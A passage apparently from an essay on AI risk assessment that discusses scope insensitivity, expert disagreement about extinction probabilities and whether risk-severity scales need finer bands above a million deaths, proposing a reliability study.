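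Assessors may also fail to distinguish between large numbers of deaths. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a related effect with human lives when they asked how many lives a $10 million medical grant would have to save to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. People judged the lives saved as a share of the total, so the same number of lives seemed less valuable when the disease killed more people.

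These studies concern how much people value lives, and an assessor who feels no difference between 10 million and a billion deaths can still write down which of the two a scenario would cause. Insensitivity is therefore a reason to distrust verbal scales, in which an assessor has to feel that one disaster is "extreme" and another only "severe". It is also a reason to use bands with numerical limits, because assessors can then compare numbers instead of relying on intuition. However, managers may ignore the new bands when they set budgets, because they may feel that anything above a million deaths is equally terrible.

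### Disagreement compared with differences in severity

The evidence so far fits two readings. The pessimistic one is that experts shouldn't rate outcomes in finer bands, because they disagree most about the extremes, don't converge after four months and can't point to a relevant record of accuracy. The optimistic one is that their disagreement, though large, is still smaller than the differences in severity within a single category.

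The tournament's figures allow a rough test. Its two groups put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and 0.38 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that means 246 million and 31 million expected deaths, respectively. These figures can be compared with two other disasters over the same period.

| Other disaster | Its expected deaths | Extinction from AI, by the experts' figure | Extinction from AI, by the superforecasters' figure |
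|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to happen, kills 1 million | 1 million | Larger | Larger |
| 10% chance, kills 800 million | 80 million | Larger | Smaller |

In the first comparison, extinction is the larger risk on either estimate, and would remain so even if its probability were as low as about 0.012 percent. Yet a scale with one top category, starting at a million deaths, would rank the certain disaster first. In the second comparison, the order depends on which estimate one accepts, and no severity scale can resolve that dispute.

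Finer bands therefore seem most useful just above the usual thresholds, where they separate events that differ a thousandfold. Near the top, they are less useful for ranking by deaths, because extinction would kill only about ten times as many people as an event that killed 800 million, and the experts' and superforecasters' estimates already differ eightfold. The band-width table given earlier also supports this.

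This test favours the optimists in one respect, because it compares the medians of two groups, and individual assessors differ more than medians do. The sceptical and concerned groups of 2023 provide a much harder test, because the organisers chose them for their disagreement. Their estimates for existential catastrophe differed about two-hundredfold, still well below the 8,200-fold difference between a million deaths and extinction.

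The pessimists also have a point about broad risks such as "misalignment", which covers scenarios with different death tolls. An assessor who must place it in a single band is mostly choosing which scenario to think about. The Delphi format avoids this by letting experts spread their points across levels. If the top level were divided, they would divide their catastrophic points among the new levels.

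That could settle the earlier comparison between environmental harm, with its 12 percent chance of catastrophe, and misalignment, with 9 percent. Suppose that environmental catastrophes would kill three million people on average, and that one of the nine percentage points for misalignment is the chance of extinction. The expected deaths are then 360,000 for environmental harm and at least 82 million for misalignment. Even if the experts had overestimated the chance of extinction a hundredfold, extinction alone would contribute 820,000 expected deaths, and misalignment would still rank first. This result depends on whether experts would assign that probability to extinction, and nobody has asked them.

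### A study that could settle the question

Saeri and colleagues call for a separate Delphi study to agree on what each severity level should mean. That would remove the gap at $50 billion and might make the limits for money and deaths consistent, but it would not show whether experts can tell outcomes above a million deaths apart. To test that, researchers would have to divide the top level, for example at 10 million deaths, 500 million deaths and extinction, and measure how consistently experts rate the same risks.

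The usual measure compares two kinds of variation in the ratings, taken here as logarithms of the death toll:

R = variation between risks / (variation between risks + variation between assessors rating the same risk).

If the average ratings of different risks are far apart and assessors mostly agree on each one, R is close to 1. If assessors differ so much that the risks blur together, it is close to 0. When n assessors average their ratings, the reliability of the average is

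n × R / (1 + (n − 1) × R).

| R for one assessor | Team of 3 | Panel of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

With an R of 0.5, a company's own team could use the finer bands with some confidence. With an R of 0.1, three colleagues would produce mostly noise, but a panel as large as the smallest group in the Delphi survey (34 people) could still rank the risks fairly consistently, and companies could use its ratings. If R were close to zero, the pessimists would be right that assessors can't tell the highest outcomes apart. The data from the 2026 survey are public, so researchers could already calculate R for the existing five levels.

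Assessors' ratings can be consistent and still wrong, because a whole panel can make the same mistake. To test accuracy, researchers could give assessors early reports of past epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, with names and dates removed, and ask them to spread 100 points over the possible death tolls. This would work up to tens of millions of deaths, the toll of the worst events on record. Beyond that, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the obstacle as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". If assessors did well on historical disasters, their ratings of larger ones would be more credible, though still unproven.

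A third part of the study would test how the scale affects decisions. Researchers could randomly give risk managers either a scale with one top category or a longer one, and ask both groups to divide a fixed budget among safeguards whose benefits the researchers had already worked out. If managers with the longer scale prevented no more expected deaths, the extra bands would not be worth the work, even if assessors could use them reliably.
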